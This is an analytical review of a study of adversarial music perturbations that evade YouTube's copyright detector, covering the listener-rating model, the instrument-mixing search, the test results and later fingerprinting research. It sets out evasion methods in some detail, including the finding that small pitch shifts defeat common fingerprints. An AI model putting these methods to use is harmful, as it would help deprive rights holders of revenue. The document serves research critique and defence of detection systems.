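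The later description seems more likely to be right. The researchers don't mention setting aside any of the 60 pairs for testing, and they present the experiment with new clips as the one that can show the model's test accuracy. If 0.1541 is a training error, the correlation of 0.9608 probably comes from the training pairs too. With ratings spread evenly from 0 to 5, an MSE of 0.1541 corresponds to an ordinary Pearson correlation of about 0.96, so the two figures may well measure the same fit. If they do, the correlation adds little to the MSE.

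A random forest's error can be much lower on its training data than on new data. Suppose the researchers trained each tree on a random sample of the pairs, drawn with replacement, and let it grow until every leaf held a single pair, which is a common setting. Any given pair then appears in the samples of about 63% of the trees, and those trees return the pair's own rating. The other 37% predict the rating from other pairs. The forest's error on a training pair is therefore about 37% of its error on an unseen pair, and its squared error about 14%. Under these assumptions, a training MSE of 0.1541 would mean an MSE of about 1.1 on new pairs, not much better than the 1.2351 for linear regression.

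The correlation is weak evidence that the features predict ratings. By the same calculation, most of each prediction would be the pair's own rating, so a forest like this would have a correlation above 0.9 with its training ratings even if the four features were random numbers.

This is a worst case, because limits on the size of the trees would make the gap smaller, and the researchers don't give the forest's settings. In their later experiment, the errors on new clips were higher than 0.1541 but well below 1.1, so the model had learned something that carried over. The ranking of the features still holds, since any such shrinkage would have affected all the errors in that table by roughly the same factor. But 0.9608 doesn't measure how well qDev ranks clips that nobody has rated.

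If "during testing" was correct after all, the figures have a different weakness. Researchers often hold back about a fifth of their data for testing, which here would be 12 pairs, and a different choice of 12 could change both the MSE and the correlation a good deal. Cross-validation would have been better. In this method, a program leaves out a few pairs, trains on the rest, predicts the missing ones, and repeats this until it has predicted every pair once. With 60 pairs and four features, this would have taken seconds.

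### What 60 averaged ratings can support

The average ratings are fairly precise. If individual ratings of a pair typically differ from the true average by one point, an average over 35 people will be off by only about 0.17. The study's weakness is its small number of clips. Its sixty pairs cover eight genres, so each genre has only seven or eight pairs, split between noise and notes. Even if each of the four features is classed only as "high" or "low", there are 16 combinations, with fewer than four pairs for each on average. That is enough to learn that loud noise bothers people more than soft noise, and perhaps that an instrument playing the right notes bothers them less than either, but not enough to learn how tolerance for a violin differs between jazz and disco.

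Duan and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They write that a drop in qDev from 4 to 1 should mean a clear improvement, but that a drop from 2.1 to 2.0 may be within the error of people's judgments. They also say that their ratings represent young people in general, not music experts or older listeners. They expected to have to rebuild the model from new ratings for speech, as *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) later did. *MAIA* (2025), a later paper on a different attack, suggests more broadly that relying on subjective ratings could keep their method from generalising.

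Averaging also hides disagreement between listeners. If a pair has an average of 2, everybody might have rated it close to 2, or half the group might have rated it 0.5 and the other half 3.5. The model learns the same number from both. In the first case, most people would need several replays to find the change, while in the second, half the group would call the clip noisy.

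## Using the model to design perturbations against a copyright detector

The usual attack looks for the perturbation with the smallest norm that makes the detector wrong. Duan and colleagues replaced the norm with qDev, their model's prediction of how different listeners would say the altered clip sounds:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{qDev}(x,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne y$$

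Here $x$ is the original recording, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ is the detector and $y$ is the song's correct identity. Each sample of the altered recording must also stay between −1 and 1 so that the file remains valid audio.

The researchers assumed an attacker who can see the detector's result for any upload but knows nothing about its design or song database. Their example was someone who puts a copyrighted song in a video to attract viewers and earn advertising money.

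### Narrowing the search

The random forest's predictions change in steps, so a program can't reduce qDev by following a gradient, as it can with a norm. Trying perturbations at random is also hopeless, because a five-second clip has 80,000 samples, and even if each could only move up or down by a fixed amount, there would be $2^{80000}$ possible perturbations.

The researchers therefore looked for a small family of sounds likely to contain good perturbations. These sounds had to fool the detector and keep qDev low. The two aims seem to conflict, because leaving the song unchanged gives the lowest deviation.

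To fool a fingerprint detector, a perturbation has to change the pattern of peaks in the spectrogram. Most peaks in music come from harmonics, whose relative strength also gives an instrument its timbre. Duan and colleagues reasoned that to keep qDev low, the perturbation should change one feature a lot and the others as little as possible, which made timbre the natural choice. Noise-like perturbations can't meet this requirement because they disturb pitch, rhythm and timbre together.

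They solved this by mixing in the song's own notes, played by other instruments. Suppose a piano plays the A at 220 Hz, which has harmonics at 440 Hz, 660 Hz and so on. A clarinet playing the same A has harmonics at the same frequencies, but in this low register the one at 440 Hz is weak and the one at 660 Hz is strong. Adding the clarinet doesn't change the note's pitch or timing, but it brightens the spectrogram at 660 Hz, where a new peak may appear. An existing peak nearby may then no longer be the brightest point in its neighbourhood, in which case the detector would drop it.

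The researchers' earlier example of an added instrument and random noise fits this reasoning. The instrument had a larger loudness deviation than the noise, but it left the pitch estimates unchanged and barely bent the rhythm path, and its qDev was lower. This single example doesn't show how often the reasoning holds.

The reasoning about the detector has a gap, because new peaks don't necessarily remove old ones. Extra hashes lower the score if the detector uses the share of the upload's hashes that match, but not if it just counts matches. YouTube doesn't publish which method it uses, so only a test could show whether the added instruments would work.

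A second singer on the same melody would also change the timbre. The researchers used only instruments because a computer can synthesise them more easily.

### Choosing the mix

The perturbation is now a weighted sum of $K$ instrument tracks, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_K$, and the program only has to choose the weights:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\; \text{qDev}\Big(x,\; x+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\delta_k\Big)$$

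$$\text{such that} \quad f\Big(x+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\delta_k\Big) \ne y, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k = \epsilon, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0$$

The weight $\theta_k$ sets how strongly track $k$ enters the mix, and $\epsilon$ is the total budget. Any track with a weight above zero must also cover all the pitches in the original, which rules out instruments that can't reach some of the song's notes.

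Strictly speaking, the budget limits the sum of the weights, although Duan and colleagues describe it as a limit on the perturbation's energy. A blend of tracks is therefore generally quieter than a single track with the same budget. If five equally loud tracks have unrelated waveforms, giving each a fifth of the budget produces only a fifth of the power of one track that gets all of it. The difference is smaller when the waveforms line up, as those of instruments playing the same notes sometimes do.

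The weights still have no gradient to follow, but there are few enough of them to try one combination after another. The researchers did this on a grid, with every weight a multiple of a tenth of the budget. For each mix, the program calculates qDev and runs a detector. It keeps the mix with the lowest qDev among those that the detector misses. Suppose there are only two tracks, a flute and a cello, and the weights are quarters of the budget:

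| Flute | Cello | qDev | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 | Misses the song |
| ¾ | ¼ | 2.5 | Misses the song |
| ½ | ½ | 2.2 | Recognises the song |
| ¼ | ¾ | 2.4 | Misses the song |
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | Recognises the song |

The even blend has the lowest qDev, but the detector recognises it, so the program chooses the mix of one quarter flute and three quarters cello.

The researchers normally used seven tracks. To count the possible mixes, picture the ten tenths of the budget as ten dots in a row, with six dividers that share them out among the tracks. This makes 16 positions, and each way of choosing six of them for the dividers gives a different mix:

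$$\binom{16}{6} = 8{,}008 \qquad\qquad \binom{19}{9} = 92{,}378$$

The second figure, 92,378 mixes, is for ten tracks, which need nine dividers. Duan and colleagues consider even that many feasible for an attacker's computer, though not very efficient. The number grows quickly with finer weights. Seven tracks with weights in twentieths would give 230,230 mixes.

A grid search finds the mix on the grid with the lowest predicted qDev. The forest's predictions are flat between steps, so many neighbouring mixes may tie. Because the model makes errors, the lowest of thousands of predictions is likely to be somewhat too low, even if the model has no bias on clips picked at random. Only ratings from listeners can check this, and the researchers collected some for the finished clips.

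### Cutting the song where its timbre changes

One mix may not suit a whole song, because a cello that blends into a quiet verse could stand out in a chorus full of brass. Duan and colleagues therefore cut each song into segments and searched for a separate mix in each one, a procedure they call dynamic clipping.

The program divides the song into short frames and calculates the timbre deviation between each frame and the next. It then cuts the song into $N$ segments at the $N-1$ largest deviations. The researchers normally used six segments. Searching them separately takes 8,008 trials per segment, or 48,048 in total, while trying every combination of mixes across all six would take about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$.

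They compared this with cutting the same music into six equal parts:

| Genre | qDev, equal parts | qDev, cuts at changes of timbre |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| Hip-hop | 3.19 | 2.93 |
| Rock | 3.20 | 2.61 |
| Classical | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| Jazz | 2.92 | 1.87 |
| R&B | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| Country | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Disco | 2.26 | 2.19 |

The average over the eight genres fell from 2.46 to 2.01. Jazz improved by more than a point, while disco barely improved. Both versions have six segments, so the experiment measures the benefit of choosing where to cut the song, but not the benefit of cutting it at all.

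Rock and hip-hop have the highest qDev in both columns. A dense recording may give the detector more peaks to match, in which case the perturbation has to be louder. This could explain why rock's qDev is high even though dense guitars mask added sounds well.

With segmentation, a listener may hear the accompaniment change at a cut if the program chooses very different instruments for neighbouring segments. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest smoothing the transitions. qDev may not reflect the problem, because none of the model's four features directly measures an abrupt change of instruments. Each feature compares the altered clip with the original, not with what came just before.

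### The test on YouTube

The search runs a detector thousands of times for each segment, so the researchers needed a detector they controlled. They built a surrogate from the published Shazam design and aimed to make it about as strict as YouTube's detector. They did not try to copy YouTube's algorithm, so YouTube could still detect a clip that fooled the surrogate.

The researchers took clips from 32 hit songs in eight genres, and YouTube recognised all of them unaltered. They then made 240 altered 30-second clips with each of four methods and uploaded them to a private channel. All the altered clips had already fooled the surrogate. (The researchers report 160 clips in their description of the set-up, but 240 per method in their results.)

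Besides their own attack, they tested random noise and Saadatpanah and colleagues' norm-based attack, using that attack's original code. They also built a masking attack, based on Qin and colleagues' two-stage method, that starts from the norm-based perturbation.

Any of these attacks can reach 100% success if the perturbation is loud enough. Duan and colleagues therefore compared the average qDev of the clips at equal success rates:

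| Attack | qDev at 20% success | qDev at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-aware | 1.64 | 2.53 |
| Masking | 2.30 | 3.60 |
| Saadatpanah and colleagues | 2.70 | Nearly 4 |
| Random noise | Highest of the four | Almost 5 |

The perception-aware attack does far better by this measure. Its qDev at 80% success is lower than the norm-based attack's at 20%. The masking attack also beats the norm-based one, which fits the evidence that masking predicts audibility better than a norm does.

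The success rates are less precise than 240 clips would suggest. With 240 independent clips, a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But the clips come from only 32 songs, and clips from the same song probably tend to pass or fail together. The researchers also don't say whether they remade all 240 clips for each success rate or divided them among the rates.

### What a qDev of 2.53 means

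On the listeners' scale, a rating between 2 and 3 means the change is noticeable but the clip is not noisy. According to the researchers' own model, the perception-aware clips that fooled YouTube 80% of the time therefore had an audible change on average. An average rating of 1.64 means people notice the change only after several replays, but YouTube caught four out of five clips at that level. Duan and colleagues admit that listeners can still notice the changes, some easily. They found the trumpet especially easy to pick out because it can compete with the lead vocal.

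The table also scores all four attacks by qDev, which only the perception-aware attack minimises. A comparison by norm would probably favour the norm-based attack, which was designed to keep a norm small, just as scoring by decibels above the masking threshold would favour the masking attack. qDev is easier to justify as the measure than a norm, since the researchers fitted it to listeners' ratings, but any error in it that favours added instruments both lowers their attack's scores in the table and steers the search towards the clips that benefit most from the error. Such errors could come from the rating scale, which is worded in terms of noise. The perception-aware attack also did best in listeners' own ratings of the finished clips, which don't share the model's errors.

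### Where the advantage comes from

The perception-aware attack differs from the other attacks in its score, and it also adds instruments instead of noise and cuts the song into segments. Two further experiments give some idea of how much each part matters.

In one, the researchers kept the seven instruments available but limited how many the program could use in a mix. They made 160 clips for each limit:

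| Instruments in the mix | Success on YouTube | Average qDev |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.13% | 2.89 |
| 3 | 80.00% | 2.73 |
| 5 | 79.38% | 2.67 |
| 7 | 80.63% | 2.59 |

The success rates differ by at most four clips out of 160, so they are effectively equal. qDev falls as the number of instruments rises, but some decrease was almost inevitable. If the limits are maximums, the program can choose from 7 mixes with one instrument, 1,456 with up to three and 8,008 with up to seven, and adding mixes can't raise the lowest qDev it finds for a given budget. Duan and colleagues report that a single instrument had to be quite loud and was easier to identify, which is a reason to think listeners would agree that blending helps. Even so, blending lowered qDev by only 0.30, while a single well-chosen instrument already scored more than a point below the norm-based attack at a similar success rate.

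The other experiment tested whether timbre was the right feature to change. The researchers made random perturbations of three kinds, without optimising any of them. For pitch they shifted notes in the spectrogram by a random frequency, and for rhythm they sped notes up or slowed them down. For timbre they added one randomly chosen instrument playing the song's own notes. They then compared success rates on YouTube at equal qDev, with 64 clips for each figure:

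| qDev | Timbre changed | Pitch changed | Rhythm changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 20% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 48% | 30% | 28% |
| 4.5 | 70% | 39% | 55% |

Timbre succeeded most often at every level. At a qDev of 1.5, the difference is small (9 successes for timbre, 6 for pitch and 5 for rhythm) and could easily be due to chance. Over all four levels, timbre succeeded with 105 of 256 clips, compared with 63 for pitch and 68 for rhythm, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

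The comparison is fair only if qDev is equally accurate for all three kinds of change. The researchers fitted the model to clips with added noise and added notes, neither of which closely resembles a melody whose notes speed up and slow down. If qDev is too high for such rhythm changes, the rhythm clips were altered less than the timbre clips at the same qDev, which would partly explain their lower success rate. Duan and colleagues also note that they could have optimised the pitch and rhythm changes, or combined all three.

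Adding a random instrument fooled YouTube 31% of the time at a qDev of 2.5, while the full attack reached 80% at almost the same score. The search must account for much of the difference. It rejects any mix that the surrogate recognises, picks instruments by qDev, and treats each segment separately. The researchers didn't test these steps one by one, and they never kept the same instruments, segments and surrogate while choosing the mix by norm instead of qDev. That experiment would have shown how much of the advantage comes from modelling listeners and how much comes from adding music instead of noise.

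### Google's response

Duan and colleagues reported the weakness to Google, which at first classified it as an abuse risk. Google told them that YouTube removes copyrighted material when the owner requests it, and eventually decided not to track the weakness as a security bug.

This answer relies on removal requests from owners, which YouTube's help page *Learn about Content ID claims* distinguishes from the automatic claims that the attack prevents. Owners who send requests have to find the videos first, which Mondaq's *Copyrights On YouTube*, a legal commentary, describes as a heavy burden for companies with large catalogues. The remedy also differs. According to YouTube, the most common policy for music claims is to "monetize", which leaves the video up and earns advertising revenue for the owner. When a song evades the detector, its owner therefore often loses revenue from a video they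 would have been happy to leave online.

### Fingerprinting since 2022

The success rates describe YouTube's detector in 2022 or shortly before. A search for later tests of adversarial music on YouTube, including in work from 2025 and 2026, found none. YouTube has since changed its detection. The best-documented change is a tool to flag AI-generated songs that resemble a musician's voice, which YouTube announced in December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How recording artists are combating deepfakes on YouTube* (2026). The tool doesn't show whether YouTube is now better at recognising an altered copy of an existing recording, which is a different problem.

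*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), a more recent preprint from a company that works on tracing media files, tested six open-source fingerprints on an index of 6,350 recordings. When other music played as loudly as the song itself, audfprint, which uses spectrogram peaks much as Shazam does, still ranked the right recording first 88% of the time. Chromaprint, another widely used fingerprint, did so only 27% of the time.

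The audfprint result supports the doubt about whether new peaks are enough to hide old ones, but it doesn't contradict the 2022 attack. The added music was unrelated to the song, and nobody had chosen it to fool a detector. Ranking the right song first is also easier than finding enough matches to justify a copyright claim.

Changes of pitch had a much greater effect. When Kazempourradi and colleagues raised the music by two semitones, audfprint found the right recording 7% of the time and Chromaprint about 1%. They also searched for the smallest pitch change that would break each match, and for both programs the median was a quarter of a semitone, the smallest step they tried. An attacker would therefore need neither a gradient nor a model of listeners to evade these programs. The 2022 pitch experiment can't show whether the same was true of YouTube, because it altered individual notes by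 random amounts and didn't transpose whole songs.

Fingerprints that use trained neural networks can handle pitch shifts better, depending on their training. In tests on spoken recordings in *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026), a shift of half a semitone reduced audfprint's hit rate to about 0.1%, while that of a neural fingerprint called GraFPrint stayed near 98%. But the neural music fingerprint in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, the best of the six overall, recognised only 6% of songs after a shift of two semitones.

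In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took large networks already trained on a great deal of music and trained them further on altered clips. Their best model identified 88% of altered clips, compared with 49% for Dejavu, an open-source program similar to Shazam. On clips with only the tempo changed, the figures were 96% and 25%. Dejavu identified 91% of clips shifted in pitch by up to five semitones. This is hard to reconcile with audfprint's near-total failure, since both programs store the frequencies of peaks, but the teams may have applied the shifts differently.

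Most of this research deals with accidental damage or simple edits. Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, tested their fingerprint on microphone recordings from music venues. *Turning music identification into a neural forward pass* (2026) covers noise, radio edits and live versions, with live versions the hardest for every method. *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions* (2026) includes edits meant to evade copyright detection, but models them as changes in pitch, tempo and playback speed. Singh and colleagues leave alterations designed to avoid detection for future work. *MAIA*, the later music attack, optimises its changes by regenerating the parts of a song that matter most to the target model, but it deals with music-analysis tasks rather than copyright filters.

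Kazempourradi and colleagues optimised perturbations to audio by following the gradient of CLAP, a neural network that represents the general sound of a recording. They fooled CLAP on all 60 songs they tried, even with perturbations 40 dB below the music. The same perturbations hardly affected the other fingerprints. Chromaprint still matched every song, and audfprint missed 12% of them at the loudest setting and none at the quietest. Neural detectors can therefore be very vulnerable to someone with access to their internals, but a perturbation designed for one kind of detector may not work on another.

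This matters for the 2022 attack because its surrogate uses spectrogram peaks. The University of Maryland summary of the earlier attack suggests that commercial systems probably rely on trained neural networks. The surrogate's perturbations did carry over to YouTube in 2022, but none of the later studies tested added instruments against a neural fingerprint.

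## How well the model predicted what new listeners heard

Duan and colleagues also tested qDev on clips not used to build the model. They altered 5- to 10-second excerpts from hit songs using four attacks: their own, Saadatpanah and colleagues' norm-based attack, a masking attack and random noise. They made each perturbation just strong enough to get the clip past YouTube's detector, so the attacks were equally effective on these clips and differed only in how they sounded.

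Two groups of listeners rated every clip against its original, on the same 0-to-5 scale as before. Group 1 (G1) consisted of 14 of the 35 people whose ratings had been used to build the model. Group 2 (G2) consisted of 15 students who were new to the study. Both groups' ratings test the model on new clips, and G2's also test it on new listeners.

### The size of the errors

The MSE was 0.4107 for G1 and 0.5848 for G2, compared with 0.1541 in the first study. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.64 and 0.76 points on the scale, up from 0.39. Each description on the scale covers one point, so an error of 0.76 is often enough to move a clip between "good quality, quiet noise" and "noticeable, slight noise".

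These are errors in predicting a group's average rating. Errors in predicting one person's rating must be larger, because listeners disagree. Noise in the averages explains little of the error. If individual ratings typically differ from the true average by one point, an average of 14 ratings is off by about 0.27, which adds about 0.07 to the MSE.

The researchers also tested the four models they had rejected:

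| Model | MSE, first study | MSE, G1 | MSE, G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Linear regression | 1.24 | 1.58 | 1.96 |
| Logistic regression | 1.66 | 1.93 | 2.21 |
| Support vector regression | 0.86 | 2.29 | 2.62 |

The random forest's error was less than a third of the next best model's with both groups, so it had done more than memorise its training clips. Between the two studies, its error for G1 rose by 0.26, slightly more than Bayesian ridge's 0.24, although Duan and colleagues say the forest's error grew the least. The forest's error grew to 2.7 times its original size for G1 and 3.8 times for G2, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 times for linear regression, as one would expect if the forest's original error of 0.1541 was a training error. Support vector regression went from second best to worst, so the first set of errors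 was a poor guide to performance on new clips.

The errors also varied by genre:

| Genre | MSE, G1 | Typical error, G1 | MSE, G2 | Typical error, G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 0.726 | 0.85 | 1.027 | 1.01 |
| Hip-hop | 0.161 | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.56 |
| Rock | 0.235 | 0.48 | 0.382 | 0.62 |
| Classical | 0.480 | 0.69 | 0.230 | 0.48 |
| Jazz | 0.153 | 0.39 | 0.333 | 0.58 |
| R&B | 0.426 | 0.65 | 1.277 | 1.13 |
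| Country | 0.444 | 0.67 | 0.299 | 0.55 |
| Disco | 0.735 | 0.86 | 1.070 | 1.03 |

For the new listeners, the typical error was more than one point in pop, R&B and disco, with R&B the worst at 1.13. G1 heard the same R&B clips, with the same predictions from the model, but the typical error was only 0.65, so much of the difference must come from the listeners. In classical and country, the model's error was smaller for the new listeners than for the people it had learned from. The researchers prepared 56 clips for this test, or about seven per genre, so one or two unusual clips could change a genre's figure a lot.

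### Small differences in qDev

Duan and colleagues warn that a drop in qDev from 2.1 to 2.0 may mean nothing. The model's errors on new clips give an idea of how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. Suppose the errors on two clips are independent, follow a bell curve and are typically 0.64 points, as for G1. If one clip's qDev is 0.1 lower than the other's, listeners would agree that it is the less altered clip only about 54% of the time. With a gap of one point, they would agree about 87% of the time.

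This is probably too pessimistic for two mixes of the same song, because the model is likely to make similar errors on both, which cancel when the mixes are compared. The attack's search relies on such comparisons to choose among thousands of mixes for each segment. The researchers never asked listeners to compare the chosen mix with the rejected ones, so nobody knows how often the search picks the mix people would prefer. They suggest a second measure may be needed to choose between instruments whose qDev is nearly equal.

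### Listeners' ratings of the four attacks

The listeners' ratings avoid the circularity of the YouTube comparison, which scored the attacks by qDev. The perception-aware attack had the lowest rating in every genre with both groups. For classical music, the ratings were:

| Attack | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-aware | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Masking | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Saadatpanah and colleagues | 3.15 | 2.91 |
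| Random noise | 3.40 | 3.12 |

(The paper labels both ratings of the norm-based attack as G1's, evidently a misprint.)

On the scale, 0.71 means perfect quality with imperceptible noise, and 1.61 means good quality with quiet noise. Rock was harder, with G1 rating the perception-aware clips 2.04 and G2 rating them 2.60, so both groups noticed the change. The researchers describe the other attacks' ratings for rock as much higher, but plot them without printing the numbers.

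The attack's lead therefore doesn't come only from scoring it by its own measure, though the size of the lead is less certain. In classical music, the new listeners rated it 0.95 points ahead of the masking attack, about half the 1.88-point lead that G1 gave it. G1 had already rated 60 pairs, some of them with added notes, and may have grown used to that kind of change. Two groups this small could also differ by chance. The scale was worded in terms of noise, which may also have widened the lead.

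Always predicting the average of the four classical ratings would give an MSE of 1.11 for G1 and 0.33 for G2. The model's errors for classical music, which seem to cover all four attacks, were 0.48 and 0.23. For the new listeners, it was only moderately better than a constant guess. This comparison is rough and slightly understates the model's performance, since nobody could have known the right constant in advance and individual clips vary more than the four averages do.

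The hip-hop clips had an average qDev of 2.06, and the listeners rated them 2.07 (G1) and 2.27 (G2). These ratings give no sign that choosing the lowest of thousands of predictions made qDev much too low.

### Alterations missing from the training clips

To see how much the noisy training pairs mattered, Duan and colleagues refitted the forest on the added-note pairs alone and compared its predictions with both groups' ratings. The MSE was now 2.0054 for G1 and 2.2944 for G2, or typical errors of 1.42 and 1.51 points. If the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, predicting 2.5 for every clip would have done about as well.

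Three of the four attacks in the test produce noise-like sounds, so the refitted model was mostly scoring a kind of alteration it had not been trained on. A forest can only average the ratings in its training data. If listeners had rated no added-note pair above 3, for example, the refitted model could never predict more than 3, even for a burst of static that everyone rates 5.

Dropping the noisy pairs also left the model with fewer examples, perhaps half as many, which alone would have raised its errors. But the error rose about fivefold for G1 and fourfold for G2, which seems too much for the smaller sample alone to explain. The researchers could have separated the two effects by removing the same number of pairs at random.

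The model may do just as badly on other changes that resemble neither noise nor added notes, such as a new key, an echo, or a passage regenerated by a neural network (as in *MAIA*). Finding out would require new listener ratings.

Duan and colleagues don't report the opposite experiment, fitting the model to noise alone and testing it on added instruments. That would be closer to the position of an attacker who tries a new kind of perturbation. Wrongly rating the new kind as harmless is a greater danger than wrongly rating it as noisy, because an attacker searching for low qDev will choose perturbations that the model underrates and avoid those it overrates.

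### Rating a song from memory

People who come across a song in a video don't have the original to compare it with. The researchers therefore played both groups sixteen 30-second clips altered by the perception-aware attack, without the originals. Listeners who knew a song rated the clip against their memory of the song, using the same scale. Judging from the numbers of answers, there were two clips per genre.

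| Genre | qDev | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 1.79 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Hip-hop | 2.71 | 2.44 | 2.64 |
| Rock | 2.57 | 2.49 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 1.63 | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| Jazz | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| R&B | 1.49 | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| Country | 1.69 | 1.45 | 2.66 |
| Disco | 2.12 | 1.48 | 2.01 |

The eight genres average 2.07 for qDev, 1.55 for G1 and 2.15 for G2. (Duan and colleagues give 1.62 and 2.12 for the two groups, which don't quite match their own figures by genre.)

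The model's errors differed between the two groups. G1's ratings were lower than qDev in every genre but followed nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on the unrounded figures. For G2, the model predicted the general level correctly but made more mistakes in the order. The correlation was 0.52, which could easily be due to chance with only eight genres. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.69, so no single set of predictions could have ranked the genres correctly for both. These correlations compare genres, not individual clips, but they are the study's only test on new music of whether qDev ranks alterations as well as the original correlation of 0.9608 implied.

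The model's largest error for G2 was on country music. It predicted a rating of 1.69, a change that people notice only after several replays, but the new listeners in G2 gave 2.66, a change they plainly noticed. G1 gave the same two clips 1.45. To four decimals, the prediction is 1.6925, exactly the country figure in the researchers' earlier experiment on where to cut songs. One of the two figures may be a copying error, although no other genre's figures match.

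It seems likely that people would miss more changes when they have to rely on memory. Memory for sound is unreliable over all but short periods, according to the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), a standard for listening tests from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Duan and colleagues report that the R&B ratings improved without the originals, and suggest that the added instruments sounded like part of the song. But in the three other genres for which they print both sets of ratings, the ratings from memory were slightly worse:

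| Genre | G1, with original | G1, from memory | G2, with original | G2, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 2.07 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.64 |
| Rock | 2.04 | 2.49 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.61 | 1.74 |

The two experiments used different clips, and the ones without originals were at least three times as long, which gave listeners more time to notice something. So neither the R&B result nor the other three can isolate the effect of memory.

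### Listeners who did not know the song

Listeners who didn't know a song answered a simpler question, whether anything about it seemed abnormal, with yes, no or not sure. G1 gave 84 answers and G2 gave 78. Nobody called an R&B clip abnormal, but at least 30% of the answers for rock were yes. Duan and colleagues report that 81.25% of G1 and 69.70% of G2 did not clearly notice the perturbations.

It is unclear how they calculated these percentages. Neither can be a share of all the answers, because 81.25% of 84 (68.25) and 69.70% of 78 (54.37) aren't whole numbers. They may have left out the "not sure" answers, which would fit counts such as 65 out of 80 and 46 out of 66, or averaged the percentages for the eight genres. Their wording suggests they counted "not sure" as not noticing. That would favor the attack, because a listener who suspects something is wrong might well choose "not sure".

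A more serious problem is that the researchers don't mention playing any unaltered clips, which would show how often these listeners call an untouched song abnormal. In Qin and colleagues' speech study, people reported noise in 19% of the clean clips, almost the same as the 18.75% of G1 not included in Duan and colleagues' figure. If listeners report problems in unaltered music just as often, G1 may not have heard the perturbations at all, but if they almost never do, nearly all of that 18.75% heard a real change.

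Duan and colleagues argue that volunteers may feel obliged to find a fault, so casual listeners would notice even less. This is plausible, but casual listeners might instead notice more. Both groups rated much noisier clips in the other experiment, and if they did so first, the perception-aware clips may have sounded normal by comparison. Including unaltered clips would have revealed either bias, and it is easy to do. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a study of perturbations that protect speech from automatic transcription, shuffled five unaltered clips among 20 altered ones without telling listeners which were which.

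### What it takes to show that clips are indistinguishable

The R&B result looks like the best evidence that listeners can't hear the perturbation, but it comes from only 18 answers, 8 from G1 and 10 from G2. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If a share $p$ of listeners would call the clips abnormal, the chance that 18 independent listeners all fail to do so is $(1-p)^{18}$. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 2.5%:

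$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/18} \approx 0.185$$

As many as 18.5% of listeners might find the clips abnormal. The limit is higher if some people answered for both clips, because their two answers are not independent. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 72 independent answers with no reports of anything abnormal.

Even that would not show that the clips are indistinguishable from the originals. Listeners may accept an extra clarinet as part of an unfamiliar song, yet pick out the altered version at once when they hear both. A forced choice tests this directly. The listener hears the original, followed by the altered clip and an untouched copy in random order, and must say which of the two is altered. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time, however suspicious they are. If listeners hear the difference in a share $h$ of the trials and guess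 in the rest, the share of correct answers is

$$c = h + \frac{1-h}{2} = \frac{1+h}{2}$$

A score of 55% therefore means that they heard the difference in 10% of the trials.

A score close to 50% is convincing evidence that listeners can't hear a change only if the test is large. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech, includes a pilot in which one listener did six trials at each level of alteration. The confidence interval at every level included 50%, but with six trials even five correct answers give an interval of about 44% to 97%. The paper therefore does not claim that the alterations are inaudible.

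To make such a claim, researchers need to decide beforehand which scores would count as audible and then run enough trials to rule them out. Suppose they count a true score of 55% or more as audible. With $n$ trials and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to five percentage points at around 385 trials. They would need more trials to be confident of ruling out 55%, since listeners who are only guessing will often score slightly above 50%.

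These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true when each person judges many clips. In Schwarzer and colleagues' test of altered speech, 15 people judged the same 12 pairs, giving 180 answers. Good listeners tend to be right repeatedly, and many people get the easy pairs right, so these answers carry less information than answers from 180 separate listeners would. The researchers' conservative test put the lower limit of the average score at 47.8%, which does not rule out guessing.

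The choice of listeners also matters. The ITU standard, which covers changes so small that people miss them without strict controls, calls for expert listeners who have practised on the material. In each trial, they grade the altered clip and a hidden copy of the original, and the analysis uses the difference between the two grades. According to the ITU, 20 listeners are often enough under tight control, but nearly inaudible changes require more.

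Duan and colleagues' volunteers were all young and none were music experts, and the researchers recommend extending the tests to experts and older listeners. G2 therefore shows how well the model predicts the ratings of new but similar listeners. Ordinary listeners are the right choice for testing whether a casual viewer would notice a perturbation, provided they also hear unaltered clips, but a claim that nobody can hear it should be tested on the people most likely to. The rock and hip-hop clips don't need such a strict test, because both groups rated them above 2, which already counts as noticeable on the scale.

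## Rebuilding the model for speech

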